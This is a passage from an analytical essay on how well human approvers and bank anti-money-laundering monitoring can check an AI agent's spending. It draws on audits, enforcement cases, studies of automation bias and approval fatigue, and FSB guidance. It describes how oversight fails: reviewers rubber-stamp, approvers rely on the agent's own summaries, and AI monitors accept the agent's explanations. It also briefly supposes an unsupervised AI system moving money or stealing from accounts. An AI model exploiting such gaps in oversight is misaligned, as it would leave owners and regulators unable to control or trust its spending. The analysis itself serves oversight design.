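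### Five conditions for a real approval

An approver can examine a purchase properly only if five conditions hold, but can still approve it if any of them fails.

1. *The approver has information that didn't come only from the proposer.* This fails if a manager approves an order because the request mentions two higher quotes, but never sees the quotes.
2. *The approver has time.* A manager with 60 requests waiting at five on a Friday probably doesn't.
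3. *The approver is competent to judge the purchase.* A finance director may know exactly what the company can afford and have no idea how much computing it needs.
4. *The approver is independent of the proposer.* An approver who reports to the person asking, or whose bonus depends on the project, isn't.
5. *The approver has the power to refuse.* This fails if the goods have already arrived, or if senior management overrules every refusal.

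In all five failures, the supplier can normally enforce the order, the bank will process the payment, and the approval will pass an audit that checks only for a signature.

### How long it takes to look

Suppose the owner of the example company personally approves every order. Approving 400 orders a month takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each, which is well over half of a full-time job, but only 3 hours 20 minutes at 30 seconds each.

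An owner who spent 30 seconds on an approval could read the supplier's name and the amount. That would catch a $50,000 order that should have been $5,000, but not much else. With 15 minutes, the owner could also look up a competing price and check whether the company used the computing it bought last month.

The slower review isn't very expensive. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, 100 hours of review cost $6,000, or 0.3% of the $2 million that the company spends.

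But human approval of individual purchases, though affordable for $5,000 orders, is impractical for very small ones, because a review costs the same however small the purchase. The payments that Ling and colleagues traced on Base averaged about 32 cents, and at the same wage even a 30-second review costs 50 cents. Reviewing $2 million of such payments a month would take about 52,000 hours, the work of more than 300 people.

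### Orders below the threshold

Companies usually deal with this by reviewing only larger orders. Suppose the example company sets the threshold at $10,000, and its 400 orders consist of 360 at $2,500 and 40 at $27,500, which still comes to $2 million. The approver would review only the 40 larger orders, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes each. Those orders account for 55% of the money, and the other $900,000 a month would go through without review.

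Per-order approval thresholds make more sense for human staff, who have limited time to place small orders, than for an AI agent, which can place enough of them to spend a great deal. A threshold based on total spending per month or per supplier would work better, since the approver would be alerted to the total however small the individual orders were.

Even an approver who sees every order can miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may not be in the action itself. For example, a company might place forty orders with a cloud provider, each unremarkable on its own, and no longer be able to function without that provider.

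### Relying on the AI agent's summary

An owner with 30 seconds per order will probably read a summary, probably one written by the AI agent. Suppose the summary describes the supplier as the cheapest of three that meet the company's needs. The owner is relying on the agent to have understood those needs, searched properly and reported the result accurately. If the agent misunderstood the needs, its summary will contain the same mistake, even without any intent to deceive, and the owner will have nothing to check it against.

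The company could give the owner something to compare each order with, such as suppliers' price lists, records of how much computing the company used, or a budget that a person wrote. It could also have another developer's AI system criticise each order. All of these take time or money, and the owner still has to read them.

It can be even harder to find out later why the AI agent chose as it did. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that approval becomes "performative" when an auditor can't follow an AI agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision. In Han's experiment with credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to cross the lending cutoff, so an auditor who had only the updated model couldn't reproduce the original refusal.

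An owner who asks in December why the AI agent picked a supplier in June may also get an explanation from a model that didn't make the choice. Han recommends renewing the AI agent's authority after any material change to the model, the way its parts are arranged or the evidence the firm keeps. The example company's owner, who signed a mandate in March and logged off, would have to come back fairly often to renew it.

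### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody checked

The best-known case of mass rubber-stamping, which the press called robo-signing, took place in US home foreclosures and did not involve AI. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender, or the company servicing the loan, usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears to know the facts of the debt. During the housing crash, loan servicers had so many of these cases that some employees signed affidavits all day without knowing whether they were true.

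Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Even if he spent all 168 working hours in a month signing, he had about one minute for each document. He had the authority to sign, and the documents looked valid. Lawyers defending homeowners exposed the practice by questioning signers like Stephan under oath.

Several large servicers suspended foreclosures in late 2010. In February 2012, the five largest agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Much of this was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances, and the settlement covered other servicing abuses as well as unread affidavits. Borrowers who had lost their homes and filed a claim got about $1,480 each. In a related case, the former president of DocX, a company whose staff had forged signatures on mortgage documents, was sentenced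 to five years in prison.

Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. The sample was small, but it suggests that lenders could have justified many of the foreclosures that the affidavits supported. This may be partly why the practice lasted. Rubber-stamping causes little visible trouble when most of the decisions are right, and the same would be true of approving a fairly competent AI agent's orders.

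An unread purchase approval is also harder to challenge than an unread affidavit. The courts required the signer of an affidavit to know the facts, so signing without that knowledge was a legal defect, and homeowners had every reason to look for one. A manager who approves an order for cloud computing usually makes no sworn statement, and if the supplier gets paid, nobody outside the company has much reason to ask whether the manager read the order.

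### Approvals on US government cards

Federal employees buy supplies with government purchase cards, and approving officials are supposed to review what they buy. GAO, the congressional auditor, tested these controls in *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008). It took one random sample of purchases over $50 between July 2005 and June 2006, and a second of purchases over $2,500. For each purchase, agencies had to produce evidence that somebody had properly authorised it and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

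| Estimated failure rate | Purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| Independent receipt | 34% | 30% |
| Either or both | 41% | 48% |

The overall rates have margins of error of about ten percentage points, so the larger purchases weren't clearly worse overall. They did worse on authorisation, partly because the test was stricter. For these purchases, GAO's test also required evidence of competing quotes or a good reason for not getting them, and ten of the 34 purchases that failed on authorisation had neither.

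The audit mainly tested paperwork and couldn't measure rubber-stamping, so the 15% and 35% figures aren't estimates of it. GAO accepted emails, purchase requests and blanket authorisations with later review as evidence of authorisation, and the initials of anyone other than the purchaser on a delivery document as evidence of receipt. Some purchases may have passed even though the approver signed without reading, and others may have failed because a careful approver lost the file.

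GAO's individual cases show more clearly what approvers missed. A postmaster charged more than $1,100 in online dating subscriptions to a government card over 15 months. The approving official didn't catch this, even though these were the only charges on the card during the audit period. At the Department of Homeland Security, a cardholder obtained the quotes required for the file by asking the person who wanted three computers to supply two "higher priced" quotes that would justify a preferred seller.

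The largest fraud was at the Forest Service, where a purchasing agent wrote about 180 cheques totalling $642,000 to a live-in boyfriend over six years. The agent also coordinated the agency's purchase card programme, which made independent checking less likely. A whistleblower eventually reported the fraud, and the agent was sentenced to 21 months in prison.

Purchases under the $2,500 threshold made up 97% of card transactions and more than half of the money spent. Most of them didn't need competing quotes.

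Some people did catch bad charges, including a National Science Foundation cardholder who noticed $1,800 of purchases at a nail salon and a women's accessories store, disputed them and got the money back. Cardholders know what they bought, so they can check the statement themselves. An approving official usually has only the statement and whatever the cardholder provides. An owner reviewing an AI agent's orders is in the approving official's position, because the agent has the information about what it bought and why.

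GAO had found higher failure rates in earlier audits of particular agencies. In 2006, 45% of Homeland Security's purchases failed the authorisation test. Some agencies had tightened their controls after earlier audits, but GAO did not attribute the lower government-wide rate to better controls because it had never tested the whole government before. A later memo from the White House budget office, OMB, required agencies to submit written card policies every year and report misuse periodically, so someone outside the agency would at least ask for the records.

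### Experiments on checking AI

Purchase approvers mostly check other people. In recent experiments, people checked AI systems better than one might expect from the office records.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of supervising an AI agent. In one group, 34 people decided on each request as it came up. Seven of the requests went beyond what the agent's task required. The participants approved 40% of these, so they were far from reliable but were not rubber-stamping.

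Another group wrote rules in advance for what the AI agent could do. In the initial sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than asking people about each request. The group had only 16 people at that point, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain, but the full sample gave a similar result. This gives companies a reason to doubt standing mandates. People seem to refuse some specific requests that they wouldn't have thought to forbid in advance.

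However, the participants were in a short study and did not have to repeat the task 400 times a month for years. The 60% refusal rate is therefore probably closer to a best case than to what an owner would manage after months of approvals.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They caught some of the errors but missed others, and scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no added errors.

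Older studies found the same tendency in simpler tasks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that failed to mention certain events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events. Students with it caught only 59%, although their gauges were accurate, because they had got used to being told when to look.

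A good AI agent would rarely place bad orders, so its approver might miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Skitka and colleagues later found in an experiment that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Participants liked these designs less, so they might be hard to keep in an office where people want to clear a queue.

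An owner could apply the second idea by writing down what the company needs that week before opening the AI agent's orders. This would take much less time than investigating every order, and it would give the owner some information that didn't come from the agent.

### How often people approve AI agents' requests

Outside experiments, the best data come from programmers, who have longer experience than most people with AI agents that ask permission. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. We can't tell from this rate whether users read the requests, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how often they refuse the bad requests.

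*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how AI agents handled users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the sample includes only reports of problems, it can't be used to estimate how often unread approvals turn out fine.

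A purchase request can be as uninformative as a command to run a script whose contents the approver can't see. For example, "Professional services, $5,000" doesn't specify what the services are.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervise agents depends on risk, trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an owner approves 50 orders from one supplier without checking them because they are tired, a system that learns from past approvals might treat this as trust in the supplier and stop requesting approval.

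*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or more uncertain actions should go to a human. That would give reviewers more time for each request, but somebody has to decide which actions count as high-impact, and reviewers wouldn't see those wrongly classified as low-impact. Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

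Sending approvers fewer requests probably helps only if the remaining ones are informative. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about websites' security certificates. How often people ignore a warning depends a lot on what it is about and how it looks.

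### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, has directly addressed approval of AI agents' actions. It published draft practices in June 2026 and a final version on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the practices, which are for banks, insurers and other financial firms, are voluntary.

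The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) distinguishes meaningful oversight from nominal or box-ticking oversight. Oversight is meaningful only if the people responsible have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The draft suggests requiring human approval or two authorisations when AI agents carry out financial transactions above a certain value. It also suggests keeping AI agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

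The final version goes further by saying that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask for approval, and that higher-risk uses need more intensive human oversight, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because purchasing controls designed for employees rely on a good deal of ordinary human judgement.

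How do these practices do against the five conditions?

Human signatory rules do best at giving people the power to refuse a payment. The draft calls for people with authority to intervene and for mechanisms to halt an AI agent. If a person has to execute each payment, the money can't leave until that person acts.

*Competence* is also covered reasonably well. Firms should make sure staff can assess the AI's output and understand its limits, and train them for the stage they supervise. But PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text's warning that AI agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools. A reviewer's understanding of an agent may therefore be out of date within months.

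To keep oversight independent, the draft recommends that the staff who design an AI system not monitor it after deployment. It also suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions, which should help if staff would otherwise be rewarded for processing requests quickly. Neither recommendation protects a reviewer whose manager badly wants the project to succeed.

The practices are weaker on the *information* given to the approver. The draft recommends recording the AI agent's reasoning at each decision point, along with the tools and data it used. Records of the tools and data can show a reviewer what the agent did, but its stated reasoning is still its own account. A firm could follow this advice without ever giving the approver a competing quote.

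The draft's largest gap is that it sets no minimum time for an individual approval, so 30 seconds would be enough. It recommends choosing a suitable frequency for oversight and says that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft's recommendations as shaped by the limits of what human review can achieve at scale. An AI reviewer would not be short of time, but a company that relies on one has replaced the human examination that the fourth premise requires.

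The draft recommends investigating people who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them, which may be its most useful idea. Whether this works depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that 1% of its orders are bad and a careful reviewer refuses exactly those. In a month of 400 orders, this reviewer has only about a 2% chance of refusing nothing, so a month without refusals would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If only one order in 1,000 is bad, the chance rises to 67%, and a month without refusals would be very weak evidence.

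The firm could get around this by mixing in test orders that a careful reviewer should refuse, as airports do when they show luggage screeners images of fake weapons. The test orders would show whether reviewers are paying attention even when real mistakes are rare, and reviewers would see bad orders more often. The draft recommends assessing whether human overseers are effective, and this seems like one of the better ways to do it.

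A bank that did all of this would make the fourth premise roughly true for larger purchases by its own AI agents. The FSB's practices don't apply to the bank's customers, however. The owner of the example company could voluntarily hire a reviewer for 100 hours a month and provide price lists, training and test orders. But the reviewer would work for the owner, who could overrule any refusal or end the arrangement the first time a review delayed an order.

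## Transaction monitoring and what it treats as suspicious

The fifth premise is that misuse would look suspicious and the bank would stop it. The law requires banks to monitor transactions, so the owner of the example company can't switch off the monitoring the way they could dismiss a reviewer. Banks catch some crime this way, though nobody knows how much. But the law defines suspicion mostly in terms of crime, and an AI agent can spend a great deal of money lawfully.

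### From a profile to a report

Monitoring starts with the profile the bank drew up when the example company opened its account. That profile includes about 400 payments a month to suppliers. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) recommends that banks link a customer's business to the payments and counterparties they expect.

Software then compares the payments with the profile and with patterns from past crimes. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a large sum arrives and leaves within a day. Others use statistical models. FATF (2026) reports that some banks and government financial intelligence units run machine-learning models on payment data to find anomalies associated with fraud and other financial crime.

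An analyst usually reviews an alert and looks for an innocent explanation. At some banks, one alert isn't enough to start a review. Bank of America's software gave each alert points and grouped alerts by customer. Until December 2023, it opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026).

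If the analyst can't explain the activity, a US bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. In that time the example company would make about 400 more payments, worth $2 million. Filing the report doesn't stop payments or close the account. In the UK, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed, and normally holds the payment for up to seven working days while it waits.

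A US bank can also restrict or close an account on its own initiative. FinCEN doesn't require closure, and accepts closer monitoring or limits on the customer's activity if they match the risk. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed banks for the names of customers they allegedly "debanked" and the reasons for closing their accounts, which gives banks a newer reason to hesitate before closing one.

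### What the law means by suspicious

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which penalises Bank of America, sets out the US test. A transaction is suspicious if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or somebody is trying to disguise money that does.
- Somebody designed the transaction to evade reporting or record-keeping rules.
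- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or isn't the sort of thing this customer normally does, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Financing terrorism and breaching sanctions are crimes, so banks report suspicions about those too. Sanctions law separately requires them to block certain payments.

An ordinary purchase of cloud computing with lawfully earned money involves no criminal proceeds and evades no reporting rule. It could still count as unexplained activity, because a payment can qualify just by being unusual, without the bank identifying a crime. This is the closest that AML law comes to covering AI-directed spending. But the bank needs only a reasonable explanation, such as "our software found a cheaper supplier". The reporting duty also concerns possible violations of law, and it isn't illegal to let an AI agent choose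 suppliers.

The bank can ask the customer for an explanation, but banks have sometimes been wary of doing so because they are not allowed to reveal that a SAR exists. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a September 2 statement in which five US agencies confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money. If the bank asked the example company's owner about a particular order, the owner would probably have to ask the AI agent what it was for. The analyst would then be judging the agent's account of the purchase, passed on by someone who hadn't read the order.

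People often overestimate how much the size of a payment matters. The table gives the main federal thresholds and applies them to the example company's $5,000 bank transfer.

| Duty of the bank | Threshold | Does the $5,000 transfer trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of a transfer and pass on details of the parties | $3,000 | Yes |
| Report suspicious activity | $5,000 in total | Only if it is suspicious |
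| Report a suspected crime when the bank can't identify a suspect | $25,000 in total | No |
| Report cash | More than $10,000 | No |

The $3,000 threshold remains in place. On November 9, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower it to $250 for keeping records of some cross-border transfers, and FinCEN dropped a similar proposal about passing details on, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Until March 2027, a lower cash-reporting threshold applies in some ZIP codes near the Mexican border, where check-cashing shops, money transmitters and similar businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

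Only the cash rule requires banks to report a transaction solely because of its size, and AI agents don't pay in cash. The bank would not have to report a lawful $5 million electronic payment by the example company just because it was large.

### Proposed changes to bank programmes

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rules for banks' AML programmes. FinCEN (2026) says the existing rules set no standard for whether a programme is effective. Its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) would require effective programmes and reflects Treasury's wish to let banks give less attention to lower risks. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and its version would have supervisors pursue "significant or systemic" failures, not minor technical ones.

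None of these changes were final in late October. FinCEN has proposed giving institutions 12 months to prepare after a final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, so the changes are unlikely to take effect before late 2027.

This is a reasonable way to catch more crime with the same staff, but it probably means less monitoring of AI-directed spending. A company that has an identified owner and buys cloud computing is the kind of customer a bank would classify as low-risk.

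Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long relationship may be decent evidence that the owner is honest, but it is poor evidence of who chooses the purchases, because a customer of ten years could have handed the spending to an AI agent last week.

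### Where the bank would react

In an ordinary month, the example company's 400 payments match its profile. All of them are lawful, so a system that detected crime perfectly would flag none.

The bank's software might flag a few of the payments, since a rapid burst can look like fraud. An analyst would probably find known suppliers and genuine invoices, and close the alert. Faquir and Werle (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Agentic Commerce*, a consultancy's briefing, that familiar warning signs may not appear when an AI agent keeps its payments within the range of normal customer behaviour. That is a serious problem if the money is criminal, but the example company's money isn't, so the bank would be right to find nothing suspicious.

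If the AI agent sent $5,000 to a cloud provider it had never used, the payment probably wouldn't raise an alert, because the company changes providers often. A payment to a country where the company had no known business might raise one, and the analyst would ask what the supplier sells. A contract and an invoice would normally be enough to close the alert.

The bank would be much more likely to react if the company's spending rose tenfold, to $20 million a month. The analyst would want to know where the extra money came from. If the owner could show that the company had won large new customers, the bank would update the profile and treat $20 million a month as normal. The inquiry might still help incidentally, because the bank's call could be the first the owner had heard about the spending in months.

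A bank could find a purchase of illegal goods harder to notice than lawful growth. If the AI agent paid $5,000 for stolen personal data, the bank would see the recipient's name, the amount and perhaps a reference, but not the goods. It would have reason to react if police had already asked about the seller. If the seller was on a sanctions list, screening should stop the payment before the money left. Otherwise, the payment might look like the other 399 payments.

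Monitoring is probably most useful against an AI system with no willing human behind it. If such a system moved $2 million a month through the account of someone whose profile listed a salary of $40,000, the mismatch would be obvious, and no truthful explanation would satisfy the bank. The example company's owner doesn't have this problem, because everything in the company's profile is true.

### Why most alerts are false

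Even for crime, monitoring has an arithmetic problem, because illicit payments are rare. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any particular bank.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its software flags 80% of the illicit payments and 2% of the lawful ones. That would produce 800 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so only about 4% of the alerts would be correct, and 200 illicit payments would be missed. Reviewing each alert for 15 minutes would take about 5,200 hours in total, a month's work for 31 people.

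The bank could make the software less sensitive. Suppose the software then flagged 0.2% of lawful payments and caught half of the illicit ones. It would produce 500 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 20% would be right, and four people could review them all in a month. But it would miss 500 illicit payments instead of 200.

A bank has a strong incentive to choose the software's less sensitive setting, because a manager can see the savings in next month's budget, while the additional suspicious payments it misses may never be discovered. It is therefore important that somebody tests what the software misses.

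The example company's orders are among the 999,000 lawful payments, so any alert about them would be a false alert. A bank that improved its software would therefore flag the company less often.

### Bank of America and TD Bank

Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, has admitted that it willfully violated anti-money-laundering law from 2018 to 2025. Its monitoring software generated plenty of alerts, but the 20-point threshold kept many from reaching an investigator. In internal tests, between 38% and 45% of the groups just below the threshold led to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

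That is about ten times the success rate in the illustration. The comparison is loose, because a group of alerts is stronger evidence than a single alert and a SAR doesn't prove a crime. Still, a slightly lower threshold would clearly have led investigators to a lot of suspicious activity. When the bank lowered the threshold, it expected to run twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff. A review of past activity found that the bank had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports, covering almost $4 billion.

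For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. In 2023, after one test showed gaps, the head of financial crimes told a manager to run it again. The conclusion from the second test was that the system was "working as intended", according to Legal 500.

The bank sometimes noticed a problem and kept the customer anyway. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders in suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The pattern fitted a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with their proceeds and export them. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts after more than 100 AML cases. The team that managed the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead.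 A bank willing to keep that customer seems unlikely to drop a lawful company because its owner had stopped reading the orders.

Bank of America's penalties totaled more than $1.21 billion, nearly all from FinCEN. They were larger than the hundreds of millions the bank had probably saved on compliance, but came more than seven years after the violations began. IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* ranks FinCEN's penalty as the third-largest in Treasury's history, after those against the crypto exchange Binance and TD Bank.

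TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US in October 2024. Its automated monitoring had skipped 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion. It skipped all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network that US companies use for routine payments. If the example company had paid its suppliers that way from a TD account, the monitoring software wouldn't have examined the payments.

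One laundering network moved more than $400 million through TD Bank, which did not report it promptly, according to ABC Color's account of FATF's new US evaluation. The bank paid about $3.1 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Some of its employees had helped the launderers, and one network gave staff gift cards worth more than $57,000.

A third case suggests that an earlier penalty doesn't always fix the problem. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the company had failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion after a 2018 order identified deficiencies in its monitoring.

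Regulators pursued these firms because their monitoring was bad, so the cases aren't evidence of how well a typical bank performs. They show that a large institution can fail for years to meet a duty it knows about, even when the payments are suspicious.

### How much criminal money authorities recover

A widely quoted 2011 UN estimate is that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate by Ronald Pol that the global rate is below 1%, and compares this with the more than $200 billion spent on financial crime compliance in 2023.

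These percentages are uncertain because nobody knows how much money criminals make. If the true total were half the usual estimate, the recovery rate would double to 2%, which would still be low.

A harder dispute is whether recovery is the right measure. Banks can report a payment, but police and courts have to seize the money. A criminal who gives up because laundering is too difficult leaves nothing to seize, so effective deterrence could lower the recovery figures.

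There is little evidence of such deterrence, though. Axelsen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Nazzari and Reuter, which found little sign that laundering has become more costly or difficult and concluded that the system mainly produces intelligence. They also cite a press estimate that laundering costs criminal organisations only about 3% in losses or fees. GCFFC, a coalition that includes banks and public authorities, concedes in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured".

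US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2023, more than 12,000 a day. In Denmark, firms filed over 80,000 reports that year, and fewer than half received any follow-up. A report without follow-up can still be useful later, when someone combines it with others. For example, FinCEN's analysis of 33,904 reports, published in September, identified about $12.7 billion in suspected digital-asset scams.

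FATF's December 2026 evaluation is the best argument that the US system works. Between 2021 and 2025, US authorities convicted individuals of money laundering in 6,441 cases, recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets and returned about $5 billion to victims, according to ABC Color. The US also received one more high or substantial effectiveness grade than in the 2016 evaluation, covered in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*. Few countries do as well. An older FATF report found that 76% of countries were technically compliant with its standards but only 21% were effective, according to CoinGeek.

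Despite these results, the US may recover only a small share of illicit money. The $18 billion comes to about $3.6 billion a year. Axelsen and colleagues cite estimates that illicit flows total $3.1 trillion worldwide and that the US accounts for about a tenth of laundering. On those figures, the US recovers a little over 1% of the money. Both estimates are shaky, but they suggest that a country can have one of the world's better systems and still leave criminals with most of their income.

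Years after a payment, investigators can use bank records to reconstruct what happened, even if the money is never recovered. US banks generally have to keep the main records for five years. Banks can also sometimes act quickly enough to stop money before it leaves, as GCFFC reports of anti-scam centres in Hong Kong and Singapore, where bank staff and police sit together. FATF's revised standards require countries to have tools for suspending or freezing payments.

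These powers would be valuable if an AI agent started stealing from people's accounts, because the victims would complain and banks could freeze whatever money hadn't yet moved on. They matter much less when the agent is spending its owner's money within its mandate, because nobody has a reason to call the bank.

### Monitoring by AI

Banks may soon be able to review far more alerts, because AI systems can do much of an analyst's work. The law firm Pillsbury reports that FinCEN's April proposal includes steps to support the use of AI in anti-money-laundering programmes and to reduce firms' fear that using it will lead to enforcement.

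Axelsen and colleagues spent eight weeks with a Danish fintech company building a prototype in which several AI agents identify customers, monitor transactions, investigate alerts and draft reports. They tested it on 816,227 trades in digital collectibles from the marketplace OpenSea. Its scoring rules produced more than three million alerts, partly because one trade could trigger several. A company would want software to investigate that many alerts, but the count doesn't measure how many were right. In one example, the system flagged a new wallet that had repeatedly traded back and forth with the same partner for $60 to $65, which suggested market manipulation.

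A human investigator needs about two hours for an average suspicious activity case and up to 21 for a complex one, according to benchmarks that Axelsen and colleagues cite. If software could do most of this work reliably, Bank of America's main reason for ignoring groups below 20 points would largely disappear. This could make monitoring much better at finding crime, but it wouldn't change what counts as suspicious, so a better AI investigator would clear the example company's orders faster.

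It could also remove the last human who might have looked at an order. The AI agent would place the order, the supplier's software would accept it, and the bank's AI would close the alert after requesting and receiving an explanation from the agent. GCFFC recommends human accountability for material compliance decisions, defined levels of autonomy, and explanations that would stand up in court. But a bank would probably not treat closing one alert about a $5,000 invoice as a material decision.

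### A rule for AI-directed payments

A government could try to add AI-directed spending to what banks monitor. The monitoring software could, for example, try to infer it from payment patterns, such as speed or unusual hours. This would mostly detect automation, because a company whose finance director chooses every supplier and then lets a program release the payments could look just like the example company.

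Labelling an AI agent's payments would work better than guessing which ones it made. Know Your Agent schemes could attach the agent's identity to each payment, and the bank could record it. If the owner labelled every payment truthfully, the bank could identify all 400 of the agent's orders each month. It would still have to decide what to do with them, since reporting 4,800 lawful purchases a year would give FinCEN far too much paperwork about one small company.

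A more practical design would follow the rule for cash. Banks already report cash transactions over $10,000, whether or not they suspect a crime, because the government wants to know about large amounts of cash. A similar rule could require one monthly report for any customer whose AI agents spent more than, say, $1 million. The example company would then generate 12 reports a year. FinCEN might need new legislation for this, because its existing powers are tied to the purposes of AML law, which don't obviously include monitoring lawful purchases.

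Such reports would help officials measure AI-directed spending, which nobody does well, and notice if a few companies were buying a large share of a resource such as computing. They would miss payments from self-hosted wallets and would depend on owners to label AI payments honestly. An owner with nothing to hide would have little reason to lie, particularly if lying to the bank were a crime. An AI system with no willing human behind it would be less likely to label its payments, though it might already stand out for other reasons.

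However, a report wouldn't stop any of the spending. To stop it, the law would have to make banks hold large AI-directed payments until a human confirmed them. Even then, the owner of the example company could confirm them all in a few minutes without reading any.

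## Humans who keep the legal power and leave the decisions to AI

An owner who has confirmed 400 payments without reading them can still refuse the next one. The owner can also withdraw the mandate, cancel the company card or close the account, and the bank will comply. If the other checks fail, humans control the spending only if somebody uses this power. Long before software could be given a budget, economists were studying why bosses often don't use it.

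### When checking stops being worthwhile

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A supervisor with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the supervisor knows much less than the subordinate and their interests are reasonably close, the supervisor does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, which gives the subordinate real authority.

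In their model, the two choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The supervisor gains B from the best project. The supervisor's investigation reveals what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate's does so with probability e. If only the subordinate learns this, they propose their own favourite, which is worth aB to the supervisor on average. The number a, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

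The supervisor's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of investigating. The first term covers cases where the supervisor is informed and picks the best project. The second covers cases where the supervisor is uninformed and approves an informed subordinate's proposal. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead and the gain is zero.

The marginal gain from checking is therefore B(1 − ae), and the supervisor should check more until the marginal cost equals that gain. The gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or as the interests of the two grow closer.

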